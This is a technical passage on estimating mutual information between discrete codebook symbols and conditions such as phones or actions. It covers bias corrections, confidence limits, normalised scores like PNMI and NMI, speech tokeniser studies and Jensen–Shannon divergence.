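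For the invented table, the correction lowers the estimate from 0.0186 to 0.0111 nats, or 0.016 bits. It doesn't change the test of independence. Bâ recommends testing with the corrected estimate to avoid false positives, but later shows that the decision is the same once the threshold moves by the same amount. The chi-squared distribution already includes the bias, so subtracting 3 from the G of 7.45 requires subtracting 3 from the threshold of 7.81 as well.

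The Miller–Madow correction can make mutual information estimates negative in sparse tables, although true mutual information is never negative. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) examines networks that divide their input space into regions and apply a single linear function within each. The symbol is the region an input falls in, and the condition is the input's class, such as the digit in an image. Occupancy is the number of distinct regions observed divided by the number of inputs. Where occupancy was below 0.05, the correction averaged 0.11 bits. Where it was above 0.3, the correction averaged 3.74 bits and lowered the average plug-in estimate from 2.59 bits to −1.15 bits. The lowest corrected estimate was −3.169 bits.

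If almost every input falls in its own region, K is close to n and the correction approaches (R − 1)/2 nats. For ten digits, this is 4.5 nats, or 6.5 bits. The plug-in estimate cannot exceed the entropy of the digits, which is 3.3 bits, so subtracting the correction gives a negative value.

Some programs count only the occupied cells when applying the formula. This avoids large negative values but can leave most of the bias, as a direct calculation for the 500-by-40 table shows. The symbols and phones are again independent and equally common, so a perfectly corrected estimate would be zero.

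| Average over repeated samples, in nats | 5,000 frames | 100,000 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in estimate | 1.50 | 0.102 |
| Corrected using all cells | −0.45 | 0.005 |
| Corrected using occupied cells | 1.11 | 0.005 |

Even with 100,000 frames, an error of 0.005 nats remains. This is negligible when measuring the strength of the dependence, but it is about five times the standard deviation under independence, so a G-test using p-values from the chi-squared distribution would wrongly reject independence almost every time.

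### Subtracting a shuffled mean

The researcher can also estimate the bias without a formula by averaging the plug-in estimates from many shuffled tables in a permutation test. The researcher then subtracts this mean from the estimate for the unshuffled table.

If the observations are independent and the symbols do not track the condition, the corrected estimate averages zero at any sample size, including the 5,000 frames in the example above. The same shuffles can be used for the permutation test. *Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation Encode Features of LFP Rhythms* used 100 shuffles per neuron, subtracted the mean shuffled value as the bias, and called a neuron informative only if its real value exceeded the largest shuffled one. For a single comparison, this criterion corresponds to a p-value of 1/101.

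Subtracting the mean estimate from shuffled data removes too much when the symbols do track the condition. Shuffling spreads each symbol over all the conditions, so the shuffled table has more occupied cells than the real one, and therefore more bias. Sheintuch, Rubin and Ziv (2022), in *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity*, measured the effect on simulated neurons that fire at particular places along a track. They used an index of information per spike, which is closely related to mutual information. With 20 minutes of data, subtracting the shuffled mean recovered only 86% of the true value.

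Their improved version scales the subtraction. It assumes that the bias in the real data is a fixed fraction of the bias in the shuffled data, and that this fraction is the same for a part of the data as for the whole. If Î₁ and Î₂ are the real estimates from the part and the whole, and J₁ and J₂ are the shuffled means, then

I = Î₂ − J₂ × (Î₁ − Î₂) / (J₁ − J₂)

This version reached 90% of the true value with less than 6 minutes of data. Sheintuch and colleagues also found an improvement for mutual information itself.

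Extrapolation uses subsamples without any shuffling. If the bias consists of one term proportional to 1/n and another proportional to 1/n², then estimates from all the data, half of it and a quarter of it are enough to eliminate both terms:

I = (8 Î_all − 6 Î_half + Î_quarter) / 3

Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, compared the two approaches in simulations of pairs of neurons. With more than about four observations per cell of the joint table, extrapolation left a small upward error and shuffling a small downward one. They suggest using the two results as rough upper and lower bounds, and they got the best estimates from a weighted combination of the two. At four observations per cell, the 500-by-40 table needs more than about 80,000 frames.

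Neither result is a guaranteed bound. If every symbol occurs exactly once in the sample, every shuffled table also has one observation per symbol and the same plug-in estimate as the real table. The subtraction then gives exactly zero, even if the codebook determines the condition perfectly.

### Allowing for unseen cells

Coverage-based estimators try to account for the cells that the sample missed. Coverage is the total probability of the values that did appear. A simple estimate of it is C = 1 − f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of values seen exactly once. If 1,000 of 5,000 observations are the only ones of their kind, the unseen values probably have a combined probability of about 0.2. The Chao–Shen estimator first multiplies every observed frequency by C, to leave room for the unseen values. It then divides each value's term in the entropy formula by the chance that a value of that frequency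 would have appeared in the sample at all:

Ĥ = −Σ C p̂ ln(C p̂) / (1 − (1 − C p̂)ⁿ)

The division gives extra weight to rare values that appeared, to account for similar values that did not. Applying the formula to H(S), H(L) and H(S, L) separately gives an estimate of mutual information.

*To BEE or Not to BEE* (La Torre, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 entropy estimators on randomly generated distributions. Chao–Shen and the related Chao–Wang–Jost estimator approached the true values with the least data, for mutual information as well as entropy. The choice of estimator can change the result greatly. In one example, La Torre and colleagues estimated how much a short program's output reveals about a secret input when the other inputs are known. From the same 500 runs, the plug-in estimate was 0.004 nats and the Chao–Shen estimate was 0.127 nats.

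*Minimax Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (2014) points out that there may be plenty of data to estimate H(S) and H(L) but too little to estimate H(S, L). In the running codebook example, 5,000 frames supply 10 observations per symbol and 125 per phone, but only 0.25 per symbol–phone cell. If the three entropies are estimated separately, their errors cannot be expected to cancel.

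The result can be worse when the corrections do cancel. In the ReLU networks with occupancy above 0.9, Chao–Shen and Chao–Wang–Jost changed the estimates by less than 0.07 bits and left them close to the entropy of the classes. Nearly every input in these networks is alone in its region, so the table of regions and the table of region–class pairs have almost the same counts. Both entropies therefore receive almost the same correction, which cancels in the subtraction. A negative value from Miller–Madow is at least recognizably wrong, whereas these estimates look plausible. Variation between training runs did not reveal the problem either, since the standard deviation of the plug-in estimate was 0.148 bits where occupancy was low and 0.025 bits where it was above 0.3.

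### Bayesian estimators

A Bayesian estimator starts from a prior, a distribution over the possible tables of probabilities, updates it with the counts, and averages the entropy or mutual information over the updated distribution. The usual choice is a Dirichlet prior, which in effect adds an imaginary count *a* to every cell. In the 500-by-40 table, adding one count per cell adds 20,000 imaginary observations to 5,000 real ones. Archer, Park and Pillow (2013), in *Bayesian Entropy Estimation for Countable Discrete Distributions*, explain that with sparse data a fixed value of *a* essentially determines the entropy estimate. Because the prior is narrow, these estimators tend to give wrong estimates with narrow intervals.

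The Nemenman–Shafee–Bialek (NSB) estimator mixes Dirichlet priors with many values of the concentration parameter a, weighted so that every entropy is about equally probable before any data are seen. Archer and colleagues handle an unknown number of symbols with a prior that allows for many rare ones. Both methods estimate entropies, so mutual information must still be calculated by subtraction. Hernández and Samengo (2019), in *Estimating the Mutual Information Between Two Discrete, Asymmetric Variables with Limited Samples*, note that the data may favour incompatible priors for the different entropies, and that the resulting mutual information estimate can be negative. NSB also retains some upward bias. In a study of spike timing, *An information theoretic method to resolve millisecond-scale spike timing precision*, the NSB estimate kept rising as the number of bins grew, so the researchers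 also subtracted the mean estimate from shuffled data.

Hernández and Samengo's method estimates mutual information directly. It is designed for many symbols and few conditions, which is common with codebooks. Its prior assumes that each symbol has its own mix of conditions, scattered around the overall mix, and a single parameter β sets how widely they scatter. A large β means all symbols have nearly the same mix, so the mutual information is low.

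β can be estimated from symbols that occur twice, but not from those that occur only once. If two conditions are equally common and symbols are independent of condition, about half of the symbols that occur twice should appear once under each condition. If a smaller fraction f is split this way, the best-fitting value is β = f/(½ − f). For example, suppose that most symbols occur once, 100 occur twice, and 25 of the 100 are split between the conditions. Then the estimate of β is 1, and the estimated mutual information is roughly 0.3 nats. If 50 were split, the estimated mutual information would be close to zero.

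In simulations with two conditions, this estimator had little bias even with 0.15 observations per effective cell. At that sampling level, the plug-in and NSB estimates were too high, as were Archer and colleagues' to a lesser extent. The estimator requires a well-sampled condition with far fewer values than the codebook has symbols, and some symbols must repeat. Its accuracy declined somewhat when the symbols fell into distinct groups that no single β could describe. It seems a good choice for two actions and 2,048 codes, but is less obviously suitable for 40 phones and 500 symbols.

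### Confidence limits and claims of near-absence

A corrected estimate still needs a range. When the dependence is clearly above zero and the cells are well filled, the plug-in estimate is approximately normal, and a 95% confidence interval is

corrected estimate ± 1.96 σ̂ / √n

where σ̂ is the standard deviation, over the observations, of ln[p̂(s, l)/(p̂(s) p̂(l))]. Bâ proves that the interval is asymptotically valid around either the corrected or the uncorrected estimate, since the correction shrinks faster than the interval as n grows. That holds for a table of fixed size. In the 500-by-40 example with 100,000 frames, an interval around the uncorrected 0.1 nats would come nowhere near the true value of zero.

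For the invented table, σ̂ is 0.19 and the interval runs from −0.015 to 0.037 nats. The interval includes impossible negative values because the normal approximation is being used too close to zero. Under exact independence, every logarithm in the formula for σ is zero, and the estimate follows a scaled chi-squared distribution instead. Resampling the observations with replacement does not easily fix this, because the resampled tables contain the chance fluctuations of the original sample plus new ones, which adds upward bias to their estimates.

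For weak dependence, the shifted chi-squared distribution from the power calculation works better. If the true mutual information is I nats, G approximately follows that distribution with a shift of 2nI. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of I at which G would be at or below its observed value 5% of the time. For G = 7.45 with 3 degrees of freedom, the shift at this limit is about 16.6. Dividing by 2n = 400 gives an upper limit of 0.041 nats, or 0.06 bits.

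An upper limit on mutual information can support the claim that any dependence is negligible, which a nonsignificant p-value cannot. If a researcher decided in advance that anything below 0.1 bits was too weak to matter, the invented experiment would support the claim that the symbols carry no meaningful amount of information about the condition, though they may carry some. With a threshold of 0.02 bits, the same data would be inconclusive. Lowering the upper limit to 0.01 bits would typically take a little over 500 independent inputs in total, if the symbols really are independent of the condition.

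The upward bias is less of a problem for a claim that dependence is nearly absent than for a claim of tracking. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026), which uses a plug-in estimate to monitor dependence during training, calls the estimate conservative because it overstates the dependence on average. If the uncorrected value is small and the sample is large, it is fairly safe to conclude that there is almost no dependence. A small corrected value is weaker evidence because the correction may have removed real dependence along with the bias.

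A Bayesian analysis can supply a credible interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability given the prior and the data. *Estimating Functions of Distributions from A Finite Set of Samples, Part 2* derives the posterior mean and second moment of mutual information, which together give a standard deviation. The formulas assume a uniform prior, so Archer and colleagues' warning about narrow intervals applies to them when the table is large. Hernández and Samengo also derive a variance for their estimator, and argue that even a small amount of information may be important if the evidence shows it is above zero.

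For a sparse table, a researcher can find an upper limit by simulating data sets of the same size with known amounts of dependence and checking which amounts would usually produce an estimate as low as the observed one. The limit depends on where in the table the researcher puts the dependence, because a sample large enough to rule out dependence in the common symbols may still provide almost no evidence about the rare ones.

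### Few observations, many symbols

If no symbol occurs more than once, researchers cannot tell from the data whether the symbols determine the condition or are independent of it, unless they assume that certain symbols behave alike. The plug-in estimate equals the entropy of the condition labels in both cases. Without that assumption, a defensible range for the mutual information would run from zero to that entropy.

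Occupancy reveals this extreme case but can miss less obvious ones. With 500 symbols and 5,000 frames, occupancy is only 0.1, yet the plug-in estimate averages 1.50 nats for independent symbols. *Efficient population coding of naturalistic whisker motion in the ventro-posterior medial thalamus*, a study of neurons that respond to whisker movements, identifies the number of observations per condition divided by the number of symbols as a better guide. In the speech example this ratio is 125/500, or 0.25, which is also the average count per cell. Publishing the ratio and the shuffled mean next to the estimate would let readers judge how much of the estimate could be bias.

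The shortage of observations becomes severe when researchers treat a sequence of symbols as one symbol. Pairs of consecutive tokens from Mimi's first codebook have 2,048², or about 4.2 million, possible values. With 25 phonemes, collecting four observations per cell of the count table would take more than a year of continuous speech. *Information Estimation with Discrete Diffusion* (Foresti, Franzese and Michiardi, 2026) avoids the table by training a neural network to learn the structure of such sequences and calculating mutual information from its outputs. In the paper's synthetic tests, this method was more accurate than the other neural estimators tested, but its estimate depends on how well the network has learned the distribution.

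## Normalised scores and the effect of codebook size

One bit of mutual information is the maximum for two equally common actions, but less than a fifth of the amount needed to identify one of 40 equally common phones. Researchers therefore often divide mutual information by an upper bound, which gives a score between 0 and 1. They use several different bounds, and the choice can determine which of two codebooks scores higher.

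### Denominators and purities

Hsu and colleagues divide by the entropy of the phone labels to get phone-normalised mutual information, or PNMI:

PNMI = I(S; L) / H(L)

This is the fraction of the uncertainty about the phone that knowing the symbol removes. The same formula works for actions or any other condition.

The name "normalised mutual information", or NMI, usually refers to a symmetric score, such as mutual information divided by the mean of the two entropies:

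NMI = 2 I(S; L) / (H(S) + H(L))

*Discrete representations in neural models of spoken language* (Higy, Gelderloos and colleagues, 2021) notes that mutual information divided by the arithmetic mean of H(S) and H(L) equals the V-measure, a score from research on clustering. V-measure is the harmonic mean of homogeneity, I(S; L)/H(L), and completeness, I(S; L)/H(S). Homogeneity is 1 when every symbol occurs with only one phone, and completeness is 1 when every phone always gets the same symbol. PNMI is homogeneity alone, so it does not fall when a codebook divides one phone among many symbols.

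A third possible denominator is log K, the largest entropy that K symbols can have.

Purity scores do not use logarithms. Phone purity is the fraction of frames labelled correctly when each symbol is assigned its most frequent phone. Cluster purity is the fraction of frames that have their phone's most frequent symbol.

The table below gives these scores for three invented codebooks, each applied to the same 200 inputs, 100 under condition A and 100 under B. The conditions take the place of phones. In the two-symbol codebook, symbol 1 occurs 90 times under A and 10 times under B, and symbol 2 occurs 10 times under A and 90 times under B. In the eight-symbol codebook, every symbol occurs 25 times. Four of them occur 24 times under A and once under B, and the other four occur once under A and 24 times under B. The last codebook gives every input its own symbol.

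| | 2 symbols | 8 symbols | 200 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.53 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Divided by label entropy (PNMI) | 0.53 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Divided by mean entropy (NMI, V-measure) | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Divided by log K | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Phone purity | 0.90 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Cluster purity | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.01 |

The eight-symbol codebook ranks above the two-symbol one on PNMI and phone purity, and below it on the other three scores. Both rankings are valid because the eight symbols carry more information about the condition but also vary in ways unrelated to it.

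Dividing mutual information by log K is hard to justify when the condition has only two values, because the mutual information then cannot exceed one bit. A 2,048-entry codebook that identified the condition perfectly would score at most 1/11, or about 0.09. For Liu's eight-entry video codebook, the maximum for two equally common actions would be 1/3. Liu's highest value, 0.117 bits, would become 0.039, although the symbols remove nearly 12% of the uncertainty about the action.

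Even with many conditions, log K may be unattainable, because most codebooks use some entries much more than others. *BEST-STD2.0* (2025), which presents a speech tokeniser, reports the ratio of H(S) to log K for codebooks of 1,024 to 4,096 entries. With k-means, the ratio falls as the codebook grows. Adding entries that no input uses also lowers a score divided by log K, even though every input keeps the same symbol.

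### One symbol per input

The 200-symbol codebook gives each of the 200 inputs its own symbol, like a serial number. PNMI and phone purity both equal 1 because each symbol occurs once, and so with only one condition. But the codebook has learned nothing general, since a 201st input would get a new symbol with no counts, leaving no basis for guessing its condition. Hsu and colleagues give this example as a reason not to compare phone purity between codebooks of different sizes.

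A milder form of the problem arises whenever K increases. If a larger codebook only subdivides the cells of a smaller one, the new symbol determines the old one, so knowing the new symbol leaves no more uncertainty about the phone than knowing the old one did. PNMI and phone purity therefore cannot fall, and cluster purity cannot rise. Separate runs of k-means don't produce exact subdivisions, but the scores usually move in the same directions.

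Symmetric scores are lower for serial numbers, but they can also be low for good codebooks. Suppose 480 symbols identify 40 equally common phones without error, with 12 equally common symbols for each phone. PNMI is 1, but NMI is 0.75, cluster purity is 0.08 and the score based on log K is 0.60. If the 12 variants correspond to real differences in pronunciation, those lower scores don't indicate a fault.

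Malan, Slabbert and Kamper (2026), in *Revisiting Lexicon Evaluation in Unsupervised Word Discovery*, point out that completeness has its own extreme case, since it is perfect when everything is in one cluster. They recommend scores, or combinations of scores, that penalise both extremes, as V-measure does. For word-like units, however, they reject both V-measure and purity. Discovered units often cut across word boundaries, so a single word label misrepresents the sound, and both scores treat "cat" and "cats" as entirely different. They replace exact matches with the edit distance between phoneme sequences, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other.

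The simplest safeguard is to compare codebooks of the same size. *Unsupervised lexicon learning from speech is limited by representations rather than clustering* (2025) warns that more clusters can artificially improve purity. One of its clustering methods chooses its own number of clusters, so the researchers adjusted the settings to get roughly the number they wanted, about 8,000 for English.

If the codebooks must differ in size, a researcher can find each symbol's most frequent phone in one half of the recordings and measure how often it is correct in the other half. In the invented example, the two-symbol codebook would still score about 0.90, and the serial numbers would score no better than guessing.

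### Adjusting for chance

Part of the rise with K comes from the upward bias of the plug-in estimate, which normalisation does not remove. Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2009) showed this in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*. They assigned data points to clusters at random, 10,000 times for each number of clusters, and compared each result with a fixed "true" grouping. The average NMI rose with the number of clusters, most visibly when there were few points per cluster. A random solution with seven clusters would therefore tend to score higher than one with three.

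Their remedy, chance-adjusted mutual information (AMI), subtracts the average chance value from both the estimate and the ceiling:

AMI = (Î − E) / (M − E)

Here Î is the plug-in estimate, M is the chosen ceiling and E is the average of Î over all shuffles of the labels. AMI averages 0 for random symbols and equals 1 when Î reaches M.

Shuffling leaves the row and column totals unchanged, so E has an exact formula. If symbol k occurs c_k times and condition l occurs r_l times, the probability that a shuffle pairs them exactly m times is

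P(m) = C(c_k, m) × C(n − c_k, r_l − m) / C(n, r_l)

Each cell's average contribution to the mutual information follows from these probabilities, and E is the sum over all cells:

E = Σ_k Σ_l Σ_m P(m) × (m/n) × ln[ n m / (c_k r_l) ]

The shuffled mean approximates this quantity. For the four-symbol table in the earlier sections, E is 0.0076 nats, almost the same as the Miller–Madow correction. Saloev and colleagues report a PNMI of 0.84 for Mimi's first codebook, and their shuffled tokens score 0.22 in one sentence and 0.29 in the other. With H(L) as the ceiling, the adjustment lowers the 0.84 to 0.79 in the first sentence and 0.77 in the second.

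AMI still depends on the choice of ceiling. In the comparison of invented codebooks, the eight-symbol codebook has an AMI of 0.75 with H(L) as the ceiling and 0.37 with the mean entropy. The two-symbol codebook has an AMI of 0.53 with either ceiling, so changing the ceiling still reverses the ranking.

Adjusted mutual information (AMI) subtracts the mean mutual information obtained after shuffling. When no symbol repeats, as with the serial numbers, shuffling doesn't change the mutual information, so the difference is zero. AMI is then 0 if the ceiling is the mean entropy, and undefined (0/0) if the ceiling is H(L).

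The adjustment does not make codebooks of different sizes comparable when data are plentiful. With a million frames, 500 clusters and 40 phones, E is about 0.01 nats, so subtracting it changes PNMI by less than 0.003. Nearly all the difference in PNMI between 100 and 500 clusters would remain, because the larger codebook's smaller cells separate phones better.

*Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection* (Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman, 2023) makes two objections to ordinary NMI. First, NMI ignores the information in the contingency table, which someone would need in addition to the symbols to recover the labels. If every input has its own symbol, like a serial number, the table is just the list of labels. Second, a symmetric denominator makes the score depend on the entropy of the algorithm's own output. In the paper's tests on methods for finding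 groups in networks, these biases significantly affected which method appeared best. The paper's argument supports dividing by the label entropy, as PNMI does, but only after correcting for the size of the table.

### VQ-APC and HuBERT

Chung and colleagues used normalised mutual information in 2020 to compare the layers of VQ-APC, a network that predicts upcoming frames of speech. They trained three networks, with a 128-entry codebook after the first, second or third layer, and compared each network's codes with 42 phones. The scores were 0.167, 0.285 and 0.406, respectively. Chung and colleagues do not say what they divided the mutual information by. If it was the label entropy, the scores are proportional to mutual information. If it was the mean of the label and code entropies, the scores also depend on how evenly each network used its codes, though not by enough to reverse the order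 of the first and third layers.

A linear classifier that predicted the phone in each frame from the code's vector supports the same order, with error rates of 43.4% for the first layer, 36.0% for the second and 30.8% for the third. Chung and colleagues argue that probing classifiers can show that information is present but have difficulty showing that it is absent, and that mutual information can show its absence. That argument holds for the codes but not for the hidden vectors behind them.

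Hsu and colleagues used PNMI in 2021 to judge the clusters that serve as HuBERT's training targets. The table gives the PNMI of each set of clusters and the word error rate of a recogniser built on a model trained with that set.

| Vectors clustered | Clusters | PNMI | Word error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acoustic measurements | 50 | 0.227 | 18.68 |
| Acoustic measurements | 100 | 0.243 | 17.86 |
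| Acoustic measurements | 500 | 0.276 | 18.40 |
| HuBERT, first round | 500 | 0.637 | 11.91 |
| HuBERT, second round | 500 | 0.704 | 10.75 |

With acoustic measurements, PNMI rises steadily with the number of clusters, but the error rate is lowest at 100 clusters. When the number of clusters is fixed at 500, better input vectors raise PNMI much more, and the error rate falls. The standard deviation of PNMI over ten k-means runs was at most 0.012 in the stability tests, so random variation between runs cannot explain these differences.

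Even at a fixed codebook size, a score for the symbols may not reflect the quality of the network's vectors. In *Learning Dependencies of Discrete Speech Representations with Neural Hidden Markov Models*, Yeh and Tang (2022) compared VQ-APC with a version that models how each code depends on earlier ones. With 50 codes, this change raised the codes' NMI from 0.134 to 0.325, but the phone error rate of a linear classifier that used the continuous hidden vectors went from 20.7% to 21.0%. The change apparently made the codes more phonetic without making phones easier to classify from the vectors.

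### Four metrics on the same codes

Higy and colleagues tested whether the choice of metric affects conclusions about codebook size and layer. They trained two kinds of network with codebooks of 32 to 1,024 entries, three times for each configuration. One kind, a VQ-VAE, learned to reconstruct speech. The other learned to match spoken captions with images, and for this one they also varied whether the codebook came after the first, second or third recurrent layer. They scored randomly initialised networks as a baseline. The test material was 5,000 spoken captions, and they measured the correspondence between codes and phonemes in four ways:

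- NMI, with the mean entropy as the denominator, computed frame by frame.
- A diagnostic classifier, trained on half of the captions to predict the phoneme from the code and tested on the other half.
- Representational similarity analysis (RSA). For pairs of captions, this method measures the edit distance between the code sequences and between the phoneme sequences, each divided by the length of the longer sequence. The score is the correlation between the two sets of distances.
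- ABX, which uses three short recordings. A and X contain the same three phonemes, such as "beg", and B differs in one, such as "bag". An error occurs if X's codes are closer to B's than to A's, and a tie counts as half an error.

For the image-matching network, NMI and the classifier agreed closely. Both gave higher scores to larger codebooks, and both scored the first two layers above the third layer and untrained networks. They agree because a classifier that receives only a code can do no better than learn how often each phoneme accompanies it, and its average log loss is then the conditional entropy H(L | S), which is also used to calculate NMI. NMI was higher for larger codebooks even though dividing by the mean entropy penalises extra symbols.

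RSA gave different results. The third layer scored about as well as the second, medium-sized codebooks did best at the first layer, and untrained networks scored very poorly. Higy and colleagues attribute this to the codes carrying information besides phonemes. If the codes also vary with the speaker, two speakers' recordings of the same words will have different code sequences, which lowers the RSA score even if each code still identifies its phoneme. A separate test supported this explanation. First-layer codes carried the most information about the speaker, and larger codebooks carried more, while training had practically removed it from the third layer.

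ABX differed most from the other measures. Codebook size affected ABX scores less, and trained networks had a smaller advantage over untrained ones. The cause was the length of the recordings. Across the configurations, ABX scores had a correlation of only 0.16 with RSA scores computed on whole captions, but 0.93 with RSA scores computed on the three-phoneme segments. Processing whole captions and then cutting out the codes for each segment did not raise the correlation with whole-caption RSA, which was 0.14.

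With a large codebook, two short recordings of the same phonemes may not share any codes. Most edit distances are then at or near their maximum, and many ABX comparisons end in ties or near-ties. Higy and colleagues confirmed that the distribution of distances was far more skewed for short segments and 1,024 codes than for whole captions or 32 codes. They advise using NMI or a classifier for short segments, especially when codebook sizes differ.

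The RSA and ABX scores did not conflict for the speech-reconstructing network. Both showed that larger codebooks corresponded less well to phonemes, and the correlation between the two scores was above 0.9 for both short and long recordings. NMI and classifier scores hardly changed with codebook size. Higy and colleagues suggest that the networks differ because the speech-reconstructing network encodes only a short stretch of sound at a time, while the other network's recurrent layers build up a representation of the whole caption.

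The choice between ABX and NMI could therefore reverse a conclusion about whether a small codebook is best for the image-matching network, with ABX favouring the small one. NMI and the classifier show whether the phoneme can be recovered from the code, while RSA is more useful for testing whether the codes represent phonemes and little else. The correspondence between codes and phonemes was modest, with the highest NMI just above 0.25 and the highest RSA correlations around 0.3.

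### Recent speech tokenisers

Studies from 2025 and 2026 still report PNMI and purity, now with codebooks of up to 10,000 entries. In *Multilingual Multi-Speaker Unit Vocoders*, Kothari, Gangwar and colleagues (2026) used k-means symbols to regenerate speech in four Indian languages. Going from 500 to 10,000 clusters had these effects for Bengali:

| Clusters | PNMI | Phone purity | Cluster purity | Word error rate (%) |
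|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.22 | 0.336 | 0.123 | 60.42 |
| 10,000 | 0.51 | 0.539 | 0.049 | 25.13 |

Here the rise in PNMI came with a real improvement, since a speech recogniser transcribed the regenerated speech much more accurately. The system regenerated the speech from the symbols alone, so finer symbols gave it more detail. The symbols also became more specific to each language. With 500 clusters, the vowel /i/ had the same most frequent symbol in all four languages, but with 10,000 it had a different one in each. PNMI computed within a single language cannot detect this change.

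A larger codebook can raise phone purity without improving speech recognition. In *Phone-purity Guided Discrete Tokens for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) studied speech affected by motor disorders. Enlarging a vector-quantised codebook from 100 to 500 entries raised phone purity from 38.6% to 43.7%, but one recogniser's word error rate stayed at about 30.6%. They also modified k-means to draw each cluster centre towards the frames of its most common phone. With 100 clusters, this raised purity by only about half a percentage point, yet the same recogniser's error rate fell from 31.57% to 30.86%.

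At a fixed codebook size, PNMI can fall even when recognition improves. In *Differentiable K-means for Fully-optimized Discrete Token-based ASR*, Onda, Kashiwagi and colleagues (2025) trained the speech model and its clusters together with a recogniser. With 100 clusters, this reduced the word error rate on clean speech from 7.6% to 5.4%, but PNMI also fell, from 0.475 to 0.456. The joint training had made the symbols more consistent between speakers, reducing the average edit distance between different people's symbol sequences for the same sentence from 42.2% to 28.8%. Using 2,000 clusters without joint training raised PNMI to 0.726, but the edit distance rose to 56.2%. PNMI does not measure this inconsistency, because each speaker's symbols can identify the phone equally well.

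Cluster purity falls when a condition is split across several symbols, but a single common condition can dominate the score. *ZeroSyl* (2026), which describes a tokeniser that produces roughly one symbol per syllable, reports a cluster purity of 20.0% for syllables. Merging redundant silence symbols raised it to 32.0%, while the syllable counterparts of phone purity and PNMI stayed high. Much of the apparent fragmentation therefore came from silence rather than speech.

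*LM-SPT* (2025) extends PNMI from phones to whole utterances. It converts each utterance's token sequence into a short hash, with about as many possible values as the codebook has entries, and measures the mutual information between hashes and transcripts. If no transcript occurs twice, this has the same problem as giving every input its own symbol, except that the labels are unique instead of the symbols. The transcript always determines the hash, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the hashes. The score would then depend only on how evenly the utterances spread across the hash values, and even random hashes could score highly.

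## Distances between symbol distributions

Researchers often compare two conditions by measuring how far apart their symbol distributions are, as Liu does for action categories in video. The rows of conditional frequencies in the invented table give the distributions P = (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10) under A and Q = (0.25, 0.30, 0.25, 0.20) under B. Total variation, the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the Jensen–Shannon divergence measure different aspects of the difference between P and Q.

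### Three measures and their questions

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |p(s) − q(s)|

The total variation distance (TV) for the invented table is ½ (0.15 + 0 + 0.05 + 0.10), or 0.15. TV measures how well someone could guess the condition from a single symbol. If A and B are equally likely, the best strategy is to guess A for symbol 1, B for symbols 3 and 4, and either for symbol 2. This strategy is right with probability ½ (0.40 + 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.20), or 57.5%, compared with 50% without the symbol. For any two equally likely conditions, the best strategy is right with probability ½ + ½ TV.

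The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages a log ratio:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ p(s) ln [p(s) / q(s)]

In *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows*, DeDeo, Hawkins and colleagues (2013) interpret KL(P‖Q) as the rate at which evidence accumulates against Q when P is the true source. Each symbol multiplies the odds in favour of A by p(s)/q(s), which is 1.6 for symbol 1 and 0.5 for symbol 4. For the invented table, KL(P‖Q) is 0.074 nats, so a symbol from A typically multiplies the odds by e^0.074, or 1.077. Starting from even odds, 40 independent symbols from A would typically bring them to about 19 to 1. When the symbols come from B, the rate is KL(Q‖P), which is 0.077 nats.

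The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which Lin (1991) introduced in *Divergence measures based on the Shannon entropy*, compares each distribution with their average, M = ½(P + Q):

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric and always finite. For the invented table it is 0.0186 nats, or 0.027 bits. DeDeo and colleagues explain it with trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. If an observer walks into a trial at random and hears one word, the divergence measures how much that word reduces the observer's uncertainty about the verdict.

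Two codebooks can have the same total variation between conditions A and B but very different Jensen–Shannon divergences (JSD). Suppose the first codebook has two symbols, with frequencies of 57.5% and 42.5% under A and the reverse under B. In the second, one symbol encodes 15% of inputs under A and none under B, another encodes 15% under B and none under A, and a third encodes the rest. Total variation is 0.15 for both, so guessing the condition from one symbol is equally accurate. But the JSD is 0.016 bits for the first and 0.15 bits for the second, because a symbol from the second sometimes identifies the condition with certainty.

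When dependence is weak, halving every difference between the rows halves total variation but divides the JSD by about four. A JSD of 0.027 bits may therefore look more negligible than a guessing accuracy of 57.5%, although both describe the same table.

Several symbols from the same condition allow a more accurate guess of that condition than one symbol does. Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence* that ln(1/ε)/JSD independent symbols, with the JSD in nats, are enough to keep the best classifier's error rate at or below ε. For the invented table and an error rate of 5%, this gives 161 symbols. The bound is conservative, since a normal approximation suggests that about 70 would be enough.

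The best classifier adds up the log ratios of all the symbols. A majority vote over separate guesses for each symbol can fail completely. Richter and colleagues also give a bound for the majority vote, but their proof assumes that single guesses are wrong equally often under both conditions. In the invented table, guessing A for symbols 1 and 2 and B otherwise is right 70% of the time under A but only 45% under B, so with many symbols from B, the majority would almost always favour A.

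### Why the Jensen–Shannon divergence is mutual information

If the two conditions are equally common, the JSD between their rows equals the mutual information between symbol and condition. The proof has three steps:

1. With equally common conditions, the overall distribution of symbols is M, so H(S) = H(M). Knowing the condition leaves an average entropy of H(S | L) = ½ H(P) + ½ H(Q).
2. Mutual information is therefore I(S; L) = H(M) − ½ H(P) − ½ H(Q).
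3. Since M is the average of P and Q, H(M) = −½ Σ p(s) ln m(s) − ½ Σ q(s) ln m(s). Substituting this and collecting the terms in p and q gives ½ Σ p(s) ln [p(s)/m(s)] + ½ Σ q(s) ln [q(s)/m(s)], which is the JSD.

This is why the mutual information and the JSD of the invented table are both 0.0186 nats. A paper that reports both for two balanced conditions has reported the same result twice, so their agreement is not additional evidence of tracking.

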